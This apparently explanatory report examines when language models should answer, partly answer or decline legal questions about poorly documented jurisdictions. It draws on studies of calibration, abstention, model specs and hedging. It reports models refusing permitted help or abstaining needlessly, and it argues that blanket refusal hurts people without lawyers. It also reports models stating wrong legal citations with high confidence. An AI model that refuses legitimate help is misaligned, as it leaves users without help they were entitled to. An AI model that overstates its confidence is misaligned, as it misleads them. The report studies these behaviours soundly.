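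Models share fewer errors when they have to write the answer themselves. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. In the three-city test, all three models named the same law about 40% of the time but the same provision only 8% of the time. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when two models independently write "section 34(2)" than when they choose the same one of four options. But software that accepted only provisions on which all three models agreed would have rejected nearly every answer.

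### Why agreement can work and still mislead

The three-city and Colombian results are compatible because models make some errors by guessing and others by recalling something false. Suppose someone asks a model for the section numbers of 100 rules in Saint Alder, ten times each. The model has learned 40 of the numbers correctly and repeats them. It has never seen another 40, so its guesses vary and are nearly all wrong. It learned the last 20 from an old version of the act, and it repeats those too.

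Of the 60 consistent answers, 20 (33%) are wrong, compared with nearly all of the inconsistent ones. Agreement is therefore very informative, but it does not catch those 20 errors. A second model is unlikely to make the same random guesses, but it will repeat the 20 errors if it learned from the same old pages. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which each error is either a wrong answer that the language models share or one specific to a single model. When every language model gives the shared wrong answer, no measure of agreement can detect it.

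Multiple-choice questions make shared errors more likely because every model sees the same tempting wrong option. Agreement was still informative in Colombia. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on only five, so when they agreed unanimously, they were right at least 95% of the time. The vote was less reliable on questions that divided them, where models that shared a popular misconception could outvote the strongest ones.

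### Signals inside the model

A model computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called its *hidden states*, as it generates each token. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small program that predicts from these numbers whether the answer is right. Tan and colleagues compared probes with other signals on errors that changed between samples and on errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

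| Signal | Errors that changed | Errors in every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Spread of meanings across samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on other questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on similar questions | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Every signal was worse at detecting repeated errors than changing ones. The spread of meanings (*semantic entropy*) fell below 0.5, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The probes did best, and adding a probe on a second model's hidden states raised the highest figure from 0.79 to 0.87. In larger models, changing errors became rarer, while repeated ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. These were small and medium-sized models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

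A developer could also look for a signal of whether the model has seen a name before, but for a statute this signal could easily mislead. New South Wales also has a Residential Tenancies Act, so the title of Saint Alder's act may register as familiar even if the model has never seen the island's version. The island's name may be familiar from travel websites. Familiarity with either name doesn't show that the model has learned section 34(2) of this act. The probes in the table are only indirect evidence of how well this approach would work, because they detect errors rather than familiarity and the questions were not about law.

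### What happens when the right authority is missing

A model that has never learned Saint Alder's act can still generate plausible provisions from other countries, none of which is right. *Commit or Abstain?* creates a similar situation in a test where models had to pick the holding that an American court had cited a case for. Demir used the 5,314 test items from the *CaseHOLD* dataset, each of which offers five holdings. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option to every item and, in 1,670 of them, replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

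Demir compared six ordinary generative models with four *decision models*, which are language models adapted to return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In the table, a wrong pick means choosing a holding when none was correct, and a needless abstention means answering "none" when the correct holding was among the options. The AUROC measures how well the probability of "none" separated items with a correct holding from items without one.

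| Model | Wrong picks | Needless abstentions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision) | 30.1% | 26.2% | 0.78 |
| d1-ultra (decision) | 41.0% | 9.5% | 0.86 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision) | 56.5% | 1.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions (decision) | 60.8% | 9.5% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | – |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 65.1% | 7.7% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | – |
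| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | – |

Jev was the most cautious model, but it also abstained on about a quarter of the items it could have answered. Gemini 3.8 Flash made only slightly more wrong picks with far fewer needless abstentions, so decision models aren't uniformly better. Their advantage is that a user can change how cautious they are. pplx-decider picked a wrong holding in more than half of the items without a correct one, yet its probabilities were the best at separating those items from the ones with a correct holding. The probabilities were useful for telling when it was wrong, but its default answers didn't make good use of them.

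Stated confidence showed a similar pattern. It was far too high, but it still ranked the answers usefully. In a pilot with 1,000 items, Demir asked GPT-6 Luna for both an answer and its confidence. The model picked a holding in 60% of the items that had no correct one, with an average confidence of 0.91. Its expected calibration error was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two decision models on the same items. But rejecting every answer with confidence below 0.90 cut its wrong picks to about the level a decision model achieved by vetoing doubtful answers.

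Comparing two models also helped. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider chose the same one, the share of all items with a wrong citation fell from 18.4% to 9.4%. But the share sent to a person for review even though the correct holding was present rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

The test covers only American case law in English, and most of the generative models were small, inexpensive ones on low reasoning settings. Larger models with more time to reason might abstain more sensibly. The answer format also matters, because the test provides a list of options ending in "none of these", and a tenant asking a legal question would not.

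### Does confidence fall with accuracy in other languages?

People in small jurisdictions often write in languages that models handle less well. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that models' confidence falls only about half as much as their accuracy, when ideally the two would fall equally. They gave 25 open decision models matching questions in 14 languages, on tasks from general knowledge to detecting harmful content. They set a confidence cutoff for each model so that 95% of the English answers above it were right, then applied the same cutoff to the other languages.

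| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Spanish | −1.8 | −0.9 | 93.4% |
| Average of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

At the same confidence cutoff, one in 20 accepted answers was wrong in English, compared with one in ten in Tamil. On knowledge questions, the kind closest to recalling law, accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. Confidence also became less reliable for separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.895 in English to 0.853 in Tamil. A stricter cutoff for Tamil could restore 95% accuracy, but the models would answer only 60% of the questions, compared with 85% in English.

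The real gap may be larger, because language models had translated about a fifth of the non-English questions. In every comparison by Du and colleagues, the tested models did better on machine translations than on human translations of the same questions. Older open models show a similar decline. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Qwen 2.5's ECE on translated exam questions rose from 17 points in high-resource languages to 27 in low-resource ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60.

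A model's confidence can also fall too far, even when its answer is right. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three decision models to classify requests to a voice assistant in 51 languages. GPT-6 Luna correctly recognised a question about the time in three languages, but with a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese. With a cutoff of 0.9 for handling requests automatically, it handled 59% of English requests and only 27% of Javanese ones. In every language, at most 8.2% of the answers above the cutoff were wrong. But in a separate task, deciding how two sentences relate, the error rate above the same cutoff reached 29% in Urdu.

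*Does System One Transfer?* (2026) found a third pattern in Indonesia's regional languages, where Jev's confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy but separated right answers from wrong ones less well than in Indonesian. Whether confidence tracks accuracy therefore depends on the task and the model. The closest evidence for questions that require knowledge is the test by Du and colleagues, in which confidence did not track accuracy.

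An unfamiliar language tends to lower a model's confidence somewhat, but an English question about Saint Alder contains no unfamiliar words apart from the island's name. In the Saudi test, the models were about as accurate in English as in Arabic, and cited the wrong articles of the Saudi law in both languages.

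## When should a model answer, answer in part or decline?

How a model should respond depends on how confident it is, how much harm a false answer would do, and what the person would do without an answer. A model that is 60% sure of a rule might reasonably state it to a law student who is curious about Saint Alder and withhold it from a tenant there.

### How sure is sure enough?

In the simplest version of the decision, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −c, and no answer scores 0. If c is 4, one wrong answer cancels out four right ones.

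Suppose the model's confidence is p and is well calibrated. It will be right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so on average answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × c

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means that p must exceed (1 − p) × c. Adding p × c to both sides and dividing by 1 + c gives the rule:

answer only if p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c is 1, 80% when c is 4 and 95% when c is 19. If a wrong answer does no harm, the threshold is 0 and any guess is worth making.

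### The tenant's question, part by part

A useful reply to the tenant would give the time limit, the section number and the general principle that landlords must return deposits by some deadline, minus proper deductions. The confidence figures and costs below are invented but plausible for a model that has learned little of the island's law.

| Statement | Confidence | c | Threshold | Average value of stating it |
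|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord must return the deposit by a deadline | 95% | 2 | 67% | +0.85 |
| The limit is 21 days | 45% | 3 | 75% | −1.20 |
| The limit has already passed | 90% | 3 | 75% | +0.60 |
| The rule is in section 34(2) | 15% | 4 | 80% | −3.25 |

The model should state the principle and leave out the section number. It is less obvious what the model should say about the time limit. The tenant moved out 35 days ago, so whether the limit has passed matters more than its exact length. Such limits are usually 30 days or less, so the model can be fairly sure that the limit has passed without knowing which one applies. That conclusion would hold even if the model had learned the old 30-day limit, an error that probably wouldn't show in its confidence. Saying only that the limit has passed is less useful than giving the exact number, but even if it is worth half as much, the threshold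 rises to only 86%.

Stating the principle, the 21 days and the section number is worth −3.60 in total, declining altogether is worth 0, and stating only the principle and the fact that the limit has passed is worth 1.45. The partial answer does best because the model is much more confident in some parts than in others. A model that must give or withhold the whole answer has to either give the tenant a guessed section number or withhold a principle it is nearly certain of.

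### A missed deadline and idle curiosity

Suppose another tenant has lost a case at Saint Alder's tribunal and asks how long they have to appeal. The model is 80% sure that the answer is 28 days. If the limit is really 14 days, the tenant could lose the right to appeal, so c might be 50 and the threshold 98%. For someone who is just curious about the island, c might be 0.25 and the threshold 20%. The model should therefore give the 28-day answer to the curious person but not to the tenant.

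The harm from misstating a deadline also depends on whether the error makes it too short or too long. A tenant who is told 14 days when the limit is 28 will file early and lose little. A model that can't state the limit can therefore still advise acting within the shortest plausible period. It shouldn't use that period to tell someone that their right has expired, because they might give up a claim they could still bring.

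People who ask about an appeal seldom say what depends on it, so a model rarely knows how much is at stake. Phrases such as "my landlord" suggest a real dispute. When a question about a deadline gives no such clue, it is safer to assume that something is at stake, because someone who is only curious loses little if the model is too cautious.

### What is no answer worth?

For many people, getting no answer is not worth exactly 0. If it is worth b, the model should answer only if

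p > (b + c) / (1 + c)

b is positive if the tenant will call a free advice line instead, and negative if the tenant will give up. If c is 4, the threshold is 80% when b is 0, 90% when b is 0.5, and 70% when b is −0.5.

Much of the disagreement over whether chatbots should answer legal questions is about these quantities. Some people want models to decline to give individual advice and refer users to a lawyer, which makes sense if b is high. Others want full answers because many users have no lawyer, which makes b low. A model could also decide whether to include each part of an answer based on its confidence in that part.

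### Declining and referring the user to a lawyer

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that developers should build systems that refuse to cross from providing legal information into practicing law. On this view, neither accuracy nor disclaimers are enough to justify crossing that line.

Some reasons for this position come from workshops that Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024) held with 20 legal experts, nearly all based in the United States, and reported in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*. The experts pointed out that lawyers are liable for negligent advice, while chatbot companies' terms leave the risk with the user. Legal privilege generally protects what a client tells a lawyer, but a court can order a company to hand over someone's chats. These concerns would remain even if a model knew the law perfectly.

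A referral helps only people who can follow it, and some of the experts warned against advice that assumes resources the user lacks. In England and Wales, around 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional support. An island of 90,000 people may have only a few lawyers, and some of them will act for landlords.

Refusal therefore tends to hurt the same people as error does. Suppose 100 tenants in California and 100 in Saint Alder ask a model about their deposits, and 70 of the Californians but only 20 of the islanders could get help elsewhere. If the model declines every question, 30 Californians and 80 islanders get no help. If it answers every question and gets 10% wrong for California and 60% wrong for Saint Alder, it misinforms 10 Californians and 60 islanders.

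Supporters of refusal can reply that some people who ask a model about the law already have a lawyer. In the dispute behind *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a woman wanted to reopen a case she had settled with an insurer. According to the insurer's account in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*, her lawyer declined and reminded her that the settlement was final, and she then turned to ChatGPT. She later dismissed the lawyer and filed dozens of motions. This is a good argument against encouraging people to overrule sound legal advice, but it doesn't apply to the Saint Alder tenant, who hasn't received any.

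### Answering in full

The case for answering in full is that affordable legal help is scarce, people want an alternative, and a model's help may be good. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) cites earlier research in which 45% of participants said they would likely ask a model for legal advice. In its own experiments, lay people tended to favour a model's advice over a lawyer's, even though they could tell them apart. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *A profession at the crossroads* (2024) notes that a model given a statute and a person's facts can produce something very close to what a lawyer would write, or perhaps better.

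A model can do that only if it has the statute. Dahl and colleagues tested models on American case law. In Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), they consider the risks especially high for people in lower courts or less prominent jurisdictions, people whose questions rest on a false premise, and people who can't judge whether an answer is reliable. They conclude that models are least able to serve the people who would benefit most from them.

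Their evidence comes from 2023 models. Current models have far more legal knowledge, but it is still weaker for poorly documented places than for well-documented ones. In the *NaijaFacts* test, the best models of 2026 got less than a third of the Nigerian statistics right.

Supporters of full answers can reply that without them, people would often get no help. People are also using models regardless of what critics advise. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported research that found signs of AI use in more than a third of that year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in two California counties.

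This reply is a good reason to lower the threshold, but it doesn't justify guessing the tenant's section number. With confidence at 15% and c at 4, the guess is worthwhile only if b is below −3.25. Having no section number would have to hurt the tenant almost as much as having a false one, which is hard to believe, because the tenant can still write to the landlord without one. The argument is much stronger for stating the general principle, which the model should do anyway.

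### Answering each part according to confidence

Dahl and colleagues describe an ideal close to a part-by-part answer. They want models to give local information, correct mistaken questions and show an appropriate level of confidence.

This approach depends on the model's confidence, which is least reliable where the model knows least. In the small test of Saudi and European data protection law, the models' stated confidence averaged 0.91 on wrong citations. A wrong Saint Alder section number with that confidence would pass the 80% threshold and go into the tenant's letter.

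Moderate errors in the confidence figures may not change most decisions. If every figure in the tenant's table moved 20 points toward its threshold, even past it, only the statement that the limit has passed would change from "state" to "withhold". But the errors in the Saudi test were much larger than 20 points.

Developers could partly avoid the problem by relying on measured accuracy for each kind of fact instead of the model's stated confidence. For example, they could treat every section number from an untested jurisdiction as doubtful, however high that confidence is. The model would then withhold some correct section numbers, but only a few for a jurisdiction like Saint Alder.

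A partial answer can also look complete. The tenant might read the general principle and not realise that the island's act could exempt some kinds of tenancy, so the model has to say what is missing.

Despite these problems, answering in part suits poorly documented law better than the alternatives. The model can state the legal principle, which a blanket refusal would leave out, without giving a section number it may have wrong.

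### Is "information, not advice" a better line?

Most of the experts in the workshops preferred a different compromise. In August 2023, Cheong and colleagues showed each group 20 realistic legal questions from a pool of 33, many of them from Reddit. Each expert picked two to four of the questions and, for each, chose among seven kinds of response or wrote their own. Most votes went to the middle of the range, such as giving relevant information or helping the user work through the question. A content warning alone got no votes, and recommending an action got few. Experts who used AI more often were more open to tailored replies. OpenAI funded the work, and no members of the public took part.

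The experts mostly accepted legal information but had reservations about legal opinions. For example, saying that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington is information, while saying that someone who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking may have committed that offence is an opinion. Cheong and colleagues relate this distinction to the way law students learn to identify the issue, state the rule, analyse the facts and reach a conclusion. Issues and rules count as information, while analysis and conclusions may be opinion.

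For poorly documented law, allowing information but banning opinions can prevent much of what a model does well and permit much of what it does badly. The model has probably not learned section 34(2), which it needs to state the rule, but applying the rule only requires seeing that 35 days is more than 21. If the tenant pastes in the current text of the section, the model can probably apply it correctly, but a ban on opinions would stop it from doing so. The ban would still let it cite a false section, because citations count as information.

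Guidelines for Texas court staff show the same mismatch. They let staff explain how to file a small claim, but not say whether it would be better than an ordinary civil action. This makes sense for a clerk, who knows the court's procedure, but a model may know the general advantages of small claims without knowing which form or fee Saint Alder requires.

The experts' other main suggestion, that models ask follow-up questions as a lawyer does at a first meeting, applies better to unfamiliar jurisdictions. Even without knowing the island's act, a model can ask when the tenant left, whether there is a written lease and what the landlord has said about deductions. The tenant will need those facts whoever gives the final answer. Some experts worried about drawing out so much private information, and one felt that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them would start to make the model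 the user's lawyer.

### Laws against practising without a licence

American rules on the *unauthorised practice of law* have long distinguished information from advice. Cheong and colleagues explain that many states prohibit people without a licence from giving legal advice, and that doing so can be a crime. In California, paralegals may gather facts and retrieve information but may not give legal advice. The boundary has never been clear, and a Connecticut court once found that a booklet about trusts and tax had crossed into legal advice.

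Other countries have different rules about who may give legal advice. In England, anyone may give general legal advice, although the law reserves some work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people. A model that declines to advise anyone because of American rules applies American law to people living outside the United States, much as it does when it gives them an American deadline.

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, seeking to have the American rules applied to a chatbot. A former Nippon employee had settled a disability claim in January 2024 (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). After a judge refused to reopen the case, she began a second lawsuit. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports that she had filed 44 motions and other papers in it, plus 14 requests that the court accept facts without proof. Nippon alleges that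 ChatGPT helped prepare all of them and that one cited a case that does not exist.

According to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI hit with lawsuit claiming ChatGPT acted as an unlicensed lawyer*, Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants a declaration that OpenAI broke Illinois law and a permanent order barring OpenAI from providing legal assistance in the state. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the case, arguing that the people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible.

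Nippon's case is about American law, which models know best, and *Designed to Cross* says that hallucination was not the underlying failure. But the case still shows that c must include harm to people other than the user, since Nippon had to respond to the filings. An order like the one Nippon wants would stop good answers as well as bad ones, and developers might respond by making their models more cautious everywhere.

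*OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that, at the time of the suit, New York legislators were advancing a narrower bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue. That ban would do little for the Saint Alder tenant, because a model can make clear that it is not a lawyer and still cite the wrong section.

### What developers tell their models

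The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, had separate rules for legal advice and uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, one was to provide information without giving regulated advice, and another was to express uncertainty.

Only OpenAI or a developer building on the model could lift the rule on regulated advice, but the rule on uncertainty was a *guideline*, which context alone can override (OpenAI, 2025). A tenant who wrote "just give me the section number" might therefore have switched off the warning that the number was a guess while the rule against regulated advice stayed in force, even though the warning is more useful for poorly documented law.

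In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Questions about an unfamiliar country's law are a good example. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that care includes following relevant professional norms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model risks paternalism if it substitutes its own judgment for the user's.

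These values favour telling the tenant what the model knows and doesn't know. They don't settle whether the model should include a section number it is unsure of, with a warning, or leave it out, since both can be honest. They also don't settle whether "professional norms" means those of the user's country. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give models little guidance on hard cases.

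OpenAI's usage policies, which govern what customers may do with its products, also restrict tailored advice that requires a licence if it is given "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", as quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*. *Can ChatGPT Give You Legal Advice in 2026?* (Kozlova, 2026), written for a company that sells a legal chatbot, notes that earlier policies had similar wording and that OpenAI said the model's behaviour had not changed, despite headlines in November 2025 that ChatGPT would stop giving legal advice. The quoted condition doesn't specify where the professional must be licensed, and a Chicago lawyer's review would add little to an answer about Saint Alder's tenancy act.

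Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and judgment than on rules of this kind. Under it, Claude should be calibrated, be open about its confidence and handle the limits of its expertise as a good professional would. The constitution also treats excessive caution as a real drawback. A partial answer is compatible with this guidance, but Claude must judge how sure it needs to be and whether it knows a particular country's law well enough.

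Models also don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against those rules. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 79% of the time on average, but did worse on the rule about regulated advice.

### How lawyers handle foreign law

Lawyers face a similar problem when a client's case involves foreign law. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most US states have adopted in some form, require lawyers to have the knowledge reasonably necessary for a matter. A lawyer who lacks it can study the subject or work with someone competent. For foreign law, lawyers usually hire *local counsel*, a lawyer qualified in the country concerned.

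Lawyers make the division explicit in formal legal opinions. Suppose a New York bank lends money to a company in Saint Alder. The bank's New York lawyers may write an opinion that the loan agreement is enforceable, but they will normally limit it to New York and US federal law as of the opinion's date. A Saint Alder firm will write a separate opinion on whether the company had the power to sign. The New York lawyers leave that question out, even though they could probably guess the answer from their knowledge of other common-law countries.

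This is abstention on one part of a question, and it works because someone else answers that part. The bank pays for both opinions, but the tenant may have nobody else to ask. Lawyers can also tell from their licence roughly where their competence ends, and a model has no equivalent.

When neither side proves what the foreign law is, an English court may presume that it is similar to English law. In *FS Cairo (Nile Plaza) v Brownlie* (2021), the UK Supreme Court limited this presumption to issues on which any differences are unlikely to matter. By that standard, a model could presume that Saint Alder makes landlords return deposits, but not that its act has the same section numbers as an English one.

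The comments to the American rules let a lawyer help outside their area of competence in an emergency if a referral is impractical, as long as they do only what is reasonably necessary. Someone in Saint Alder whose landlord is changing the locks tonight could face such an emergency. If a model knows only that common-law countries usually require a court order for an eviction, it should tell them that, even if it cannot cite the section of the law.

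## How should an uncertain legal answer be worded?

The wording of a legal answer has to show the reader how sure the model is of each part. A *disclaimer* is a general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", that covers a whole answer or every answer. A *hedge* marks one claim as uncertain, as in "the limit has probably passed". *Claim-level hedging* shows how certain the model is of each claim separately.

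### The same warning on every answer

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 tenancy questions, gets 30 wrong, and puts the same disclaimer under every answer. A reader who takes the disclaimer seriously can only conclude that each answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the chatbot instead hedges only 40 of the answers, including 25 of the wrong ones, the hedged answers are wrong 63% of the time and the others 8% of the time, so the reader knows which ones to check.

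In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read exchanges from a puzzle task and rated how likely the latest move was to be correct, from 0 to 100. When the messages were generic, people rated wrong moves as highly as right ones. When the messages contained hedges, people rated right moves 27.7 points higher than wrong ones. Detailed messages without hedges produced a gap of 16.8 points, so detail may account for part of the benefit. The gap was only 8.8 points in an exploratory group that saw "self-hedged" messages, so hedges don't help equally in every form.

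Longer warnings don't solve the problem either. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual one-line disclaimer, while the others first went through a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. The cards made people warier in general, lowering average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, but no more confident about deciding when to use a model (3.85, compared with 3.97 for the disclaimer group). The study didn't measure whether their decisions improved.

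One experiment did find a benefit from a fixed disclaimer. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design, and then answered again. For one group, all the advice ended with the same reminder to verify it. This group got better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice on the logic questions, but not on the bean estimates.

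The reminder probably helped because a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer, so a reader who slows down can find the mistake. Bo and colleagues excluded questions that people can answer only if they already know a fact. The tenant's question is of that kind, since careful thought won't reveal that the rule is in section 34(2). Each participant saw the reminder only four times, and the researchers warn that regular users may learn to ignore it.

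### Letting a model leave the number out

A model can also express doubt about a section number by omitting it. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (Liao, 2026) tested how readily models do this, using 238 four-option questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar exams, 118 on civil law and 120 on criminal law. Four models had to reason through each question before choosing an answer. They were not asked for citations but cited articles in 71–96% of their civil-law answers.

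In a separate test, Liao gave the models the number of each civil provision and asked them to recite its text or reply that they were unsure. GPT-4o-mini replied that it was unsure every time, yet it had cited articles in 89.7% of its ordinary answers. Liao then repeated the civil-law questions with an added instruction that a model could reason without naming an article if it was unsure of the exact number.

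| Model | Unsure when asked to recite | Answers citing an article: before → after | Correct answers: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 89.7% → 4.9% | 37.1% → 38.0% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 92.4% | 79.5% → 5.1% | 42.5% → 42.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9.3% | 70.7% → 5.3% | 71.3% → 71.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 10.2% | 96.4% → 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.4% |

Three of the models almost stopped giving citations, and their accuracy changed by less than a point. Their answers hadn't depended on the article numbers they had been adding.

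These models were also bad at giving the right article number, which a model might manage even when it can't recite the article. When Liao gave them the facts of a civil case and asked for up to three articles, Qwen included the governing one 42% of the time, and the other three models did so only 5–7% of the time.

The added sentence doesn't seem to have made the models check their own knowledge. Gemma's answers expressed uncertainty about only 9% of the provisions, but it dropped nearly all its citations, as if the sentence allowed it to skip any citation. Qwen's knowledge covered far more of the articles, and it kept over half of its citations. That is closer to what a tenant needs, though Liao did not establish that those citations were right.

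Permission worked much better in the Taiwan test than the instruction not to guess did in the American test by Chen and colleagues. The citation was the answer in the American test, but in the Taiwan test a model could omit it and still complete the task. The Saint Alder tenant asks for the section number directly, so it may be harder for a model to leave out.

All four models were small, inexpensive or about two years old, and stronger ones may respond differently. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model could reach the right answer by eliminating options, which made accuracy less likely to change when citations disappeared. The test also doesn't show that every dropped citation was wrong. GPT-4o-mini probably lost few useful citations, because only about 8% of its ordinary civil-law answers had named the governing article. Qwen had named it in 53%, so the permission could remove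 many useful citations. The permission therefore makes most sense for jurisdictions that a model knows badly.

The three models that stopped citing articles still referred to the law in general terms in 85.7% of their answers, with phrases such as "under the Civil Code". Such phrases sound authoritative but give the reader little to check. They help the tenant only if they name an act the tenant can look up.

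### How people respond to hedges

Most experiments on hedging use medical or trivia questions, so applying them to law involves some guesswork. The most detailed is *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), in which 404 people answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and everyone could look things up elsewhere.

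People who saw no hedges got 63.9% of the questions right. When half the answers had a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems..."), this rose to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...") raised it to 67.9%, which could be chance. People without the search engine got 74.2% right, so in this test first-person hedges offset most, but not all, of the harm done by an unreliable system.

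Hedging helped mainly when the answer was wrong. In the first-person group, people rejected 52.0% of the wrong answers that had a hedge and 43.6% of those that didn't. Hedges on right answers lowered their accuracy by only 3 points. People in this group were also more likely to report searching the internet when an answer was hedged (34.1%) than when it wasn't (23.0%).

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, recommends first-person phrases based on this study. It also advises developers to test them on real users because such measures can backfire. The evidence for the first person is weaker than this recommendation suggests, since a direct comparison of the two kinds of hedge found no significant difference in agreement with the system or in accuracy.

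A better reason to use the first person in legal answers is that readers are more likely to attribute the uncertainty to the model. When asked why the system was uncertain, 20.7% of the first-person group pointed to the system's limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A tenant who reads "it is unclear how long the landlord has" may think that Saint Alder's law is unsettled and accept a poor offer, when in fact the law is clear and the model just hasn't learned it. "I don't know how long the landlord has" avoids this misunderstanding.

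### Numbers or words?

People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more precise than words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

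In a follow-up experiment with 5,151 people, percentages, labels and confidence wording had only small effects on how people judged an answer, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The small size of the effects is more worrying than their disappearance, because the tenant has to decide what to write before finding out.

Words are vague too, and people differ over what "very confident" means. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reduces this problem by matching phrases to the average probabilities people attach to them, based on a meta-analysis of 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". This can keep a model from using "probably" for a 30% guess. A word with a reason is likely to be more useful to the tenant than "90%", because the tenant can judge the reason.

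### Does marking each claim lead people to check more?

The finding that most complicates the case for claim-level hedging comes from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026). The study gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each uncertain word.

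People who saw a score for each step checked less. They clicked on a source for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores, and did a web search for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often, 73.0% of the time compared with 67.4%. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the step scores may have been clear enough for people to judge the answer without outside sources. This is a problem because the scores are often unreliable. They also appeared in an interactive diagram of claims and supporting arguments, which is very different from a sentence saying "I don't know the section number". The hedges in the study by Kim and colleagues were ordinary sentences, and people reported checking more when they saw one. Still, a legal answer shouldn't rely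 on the hedge alone to make someone check, and should say what to look up.

Hedging individual claims also affects how much readers trust the claims without hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that American participants relied heavily on a model's answers whether the answers stated confidence or only implied it. If the tenant sees "probably" in one sentence and a section number with no hedge in the next, they may trust the number more.

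### Hedges in other languages

A translated hedge may be weaker than the original. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* tested this with 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants read the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...", to a hard geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, both in English and in their other language.

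French and German hedges worked about as well as English ones. In Japanese, people were more willing to rely on an answer whether it expressed certainty or doubt. They relied on 79% of answers with emphatic phrases, compared with 66% in English. Polite Japanese uses words for "I think" and "maybe" so often that readers may not take them as a warning.

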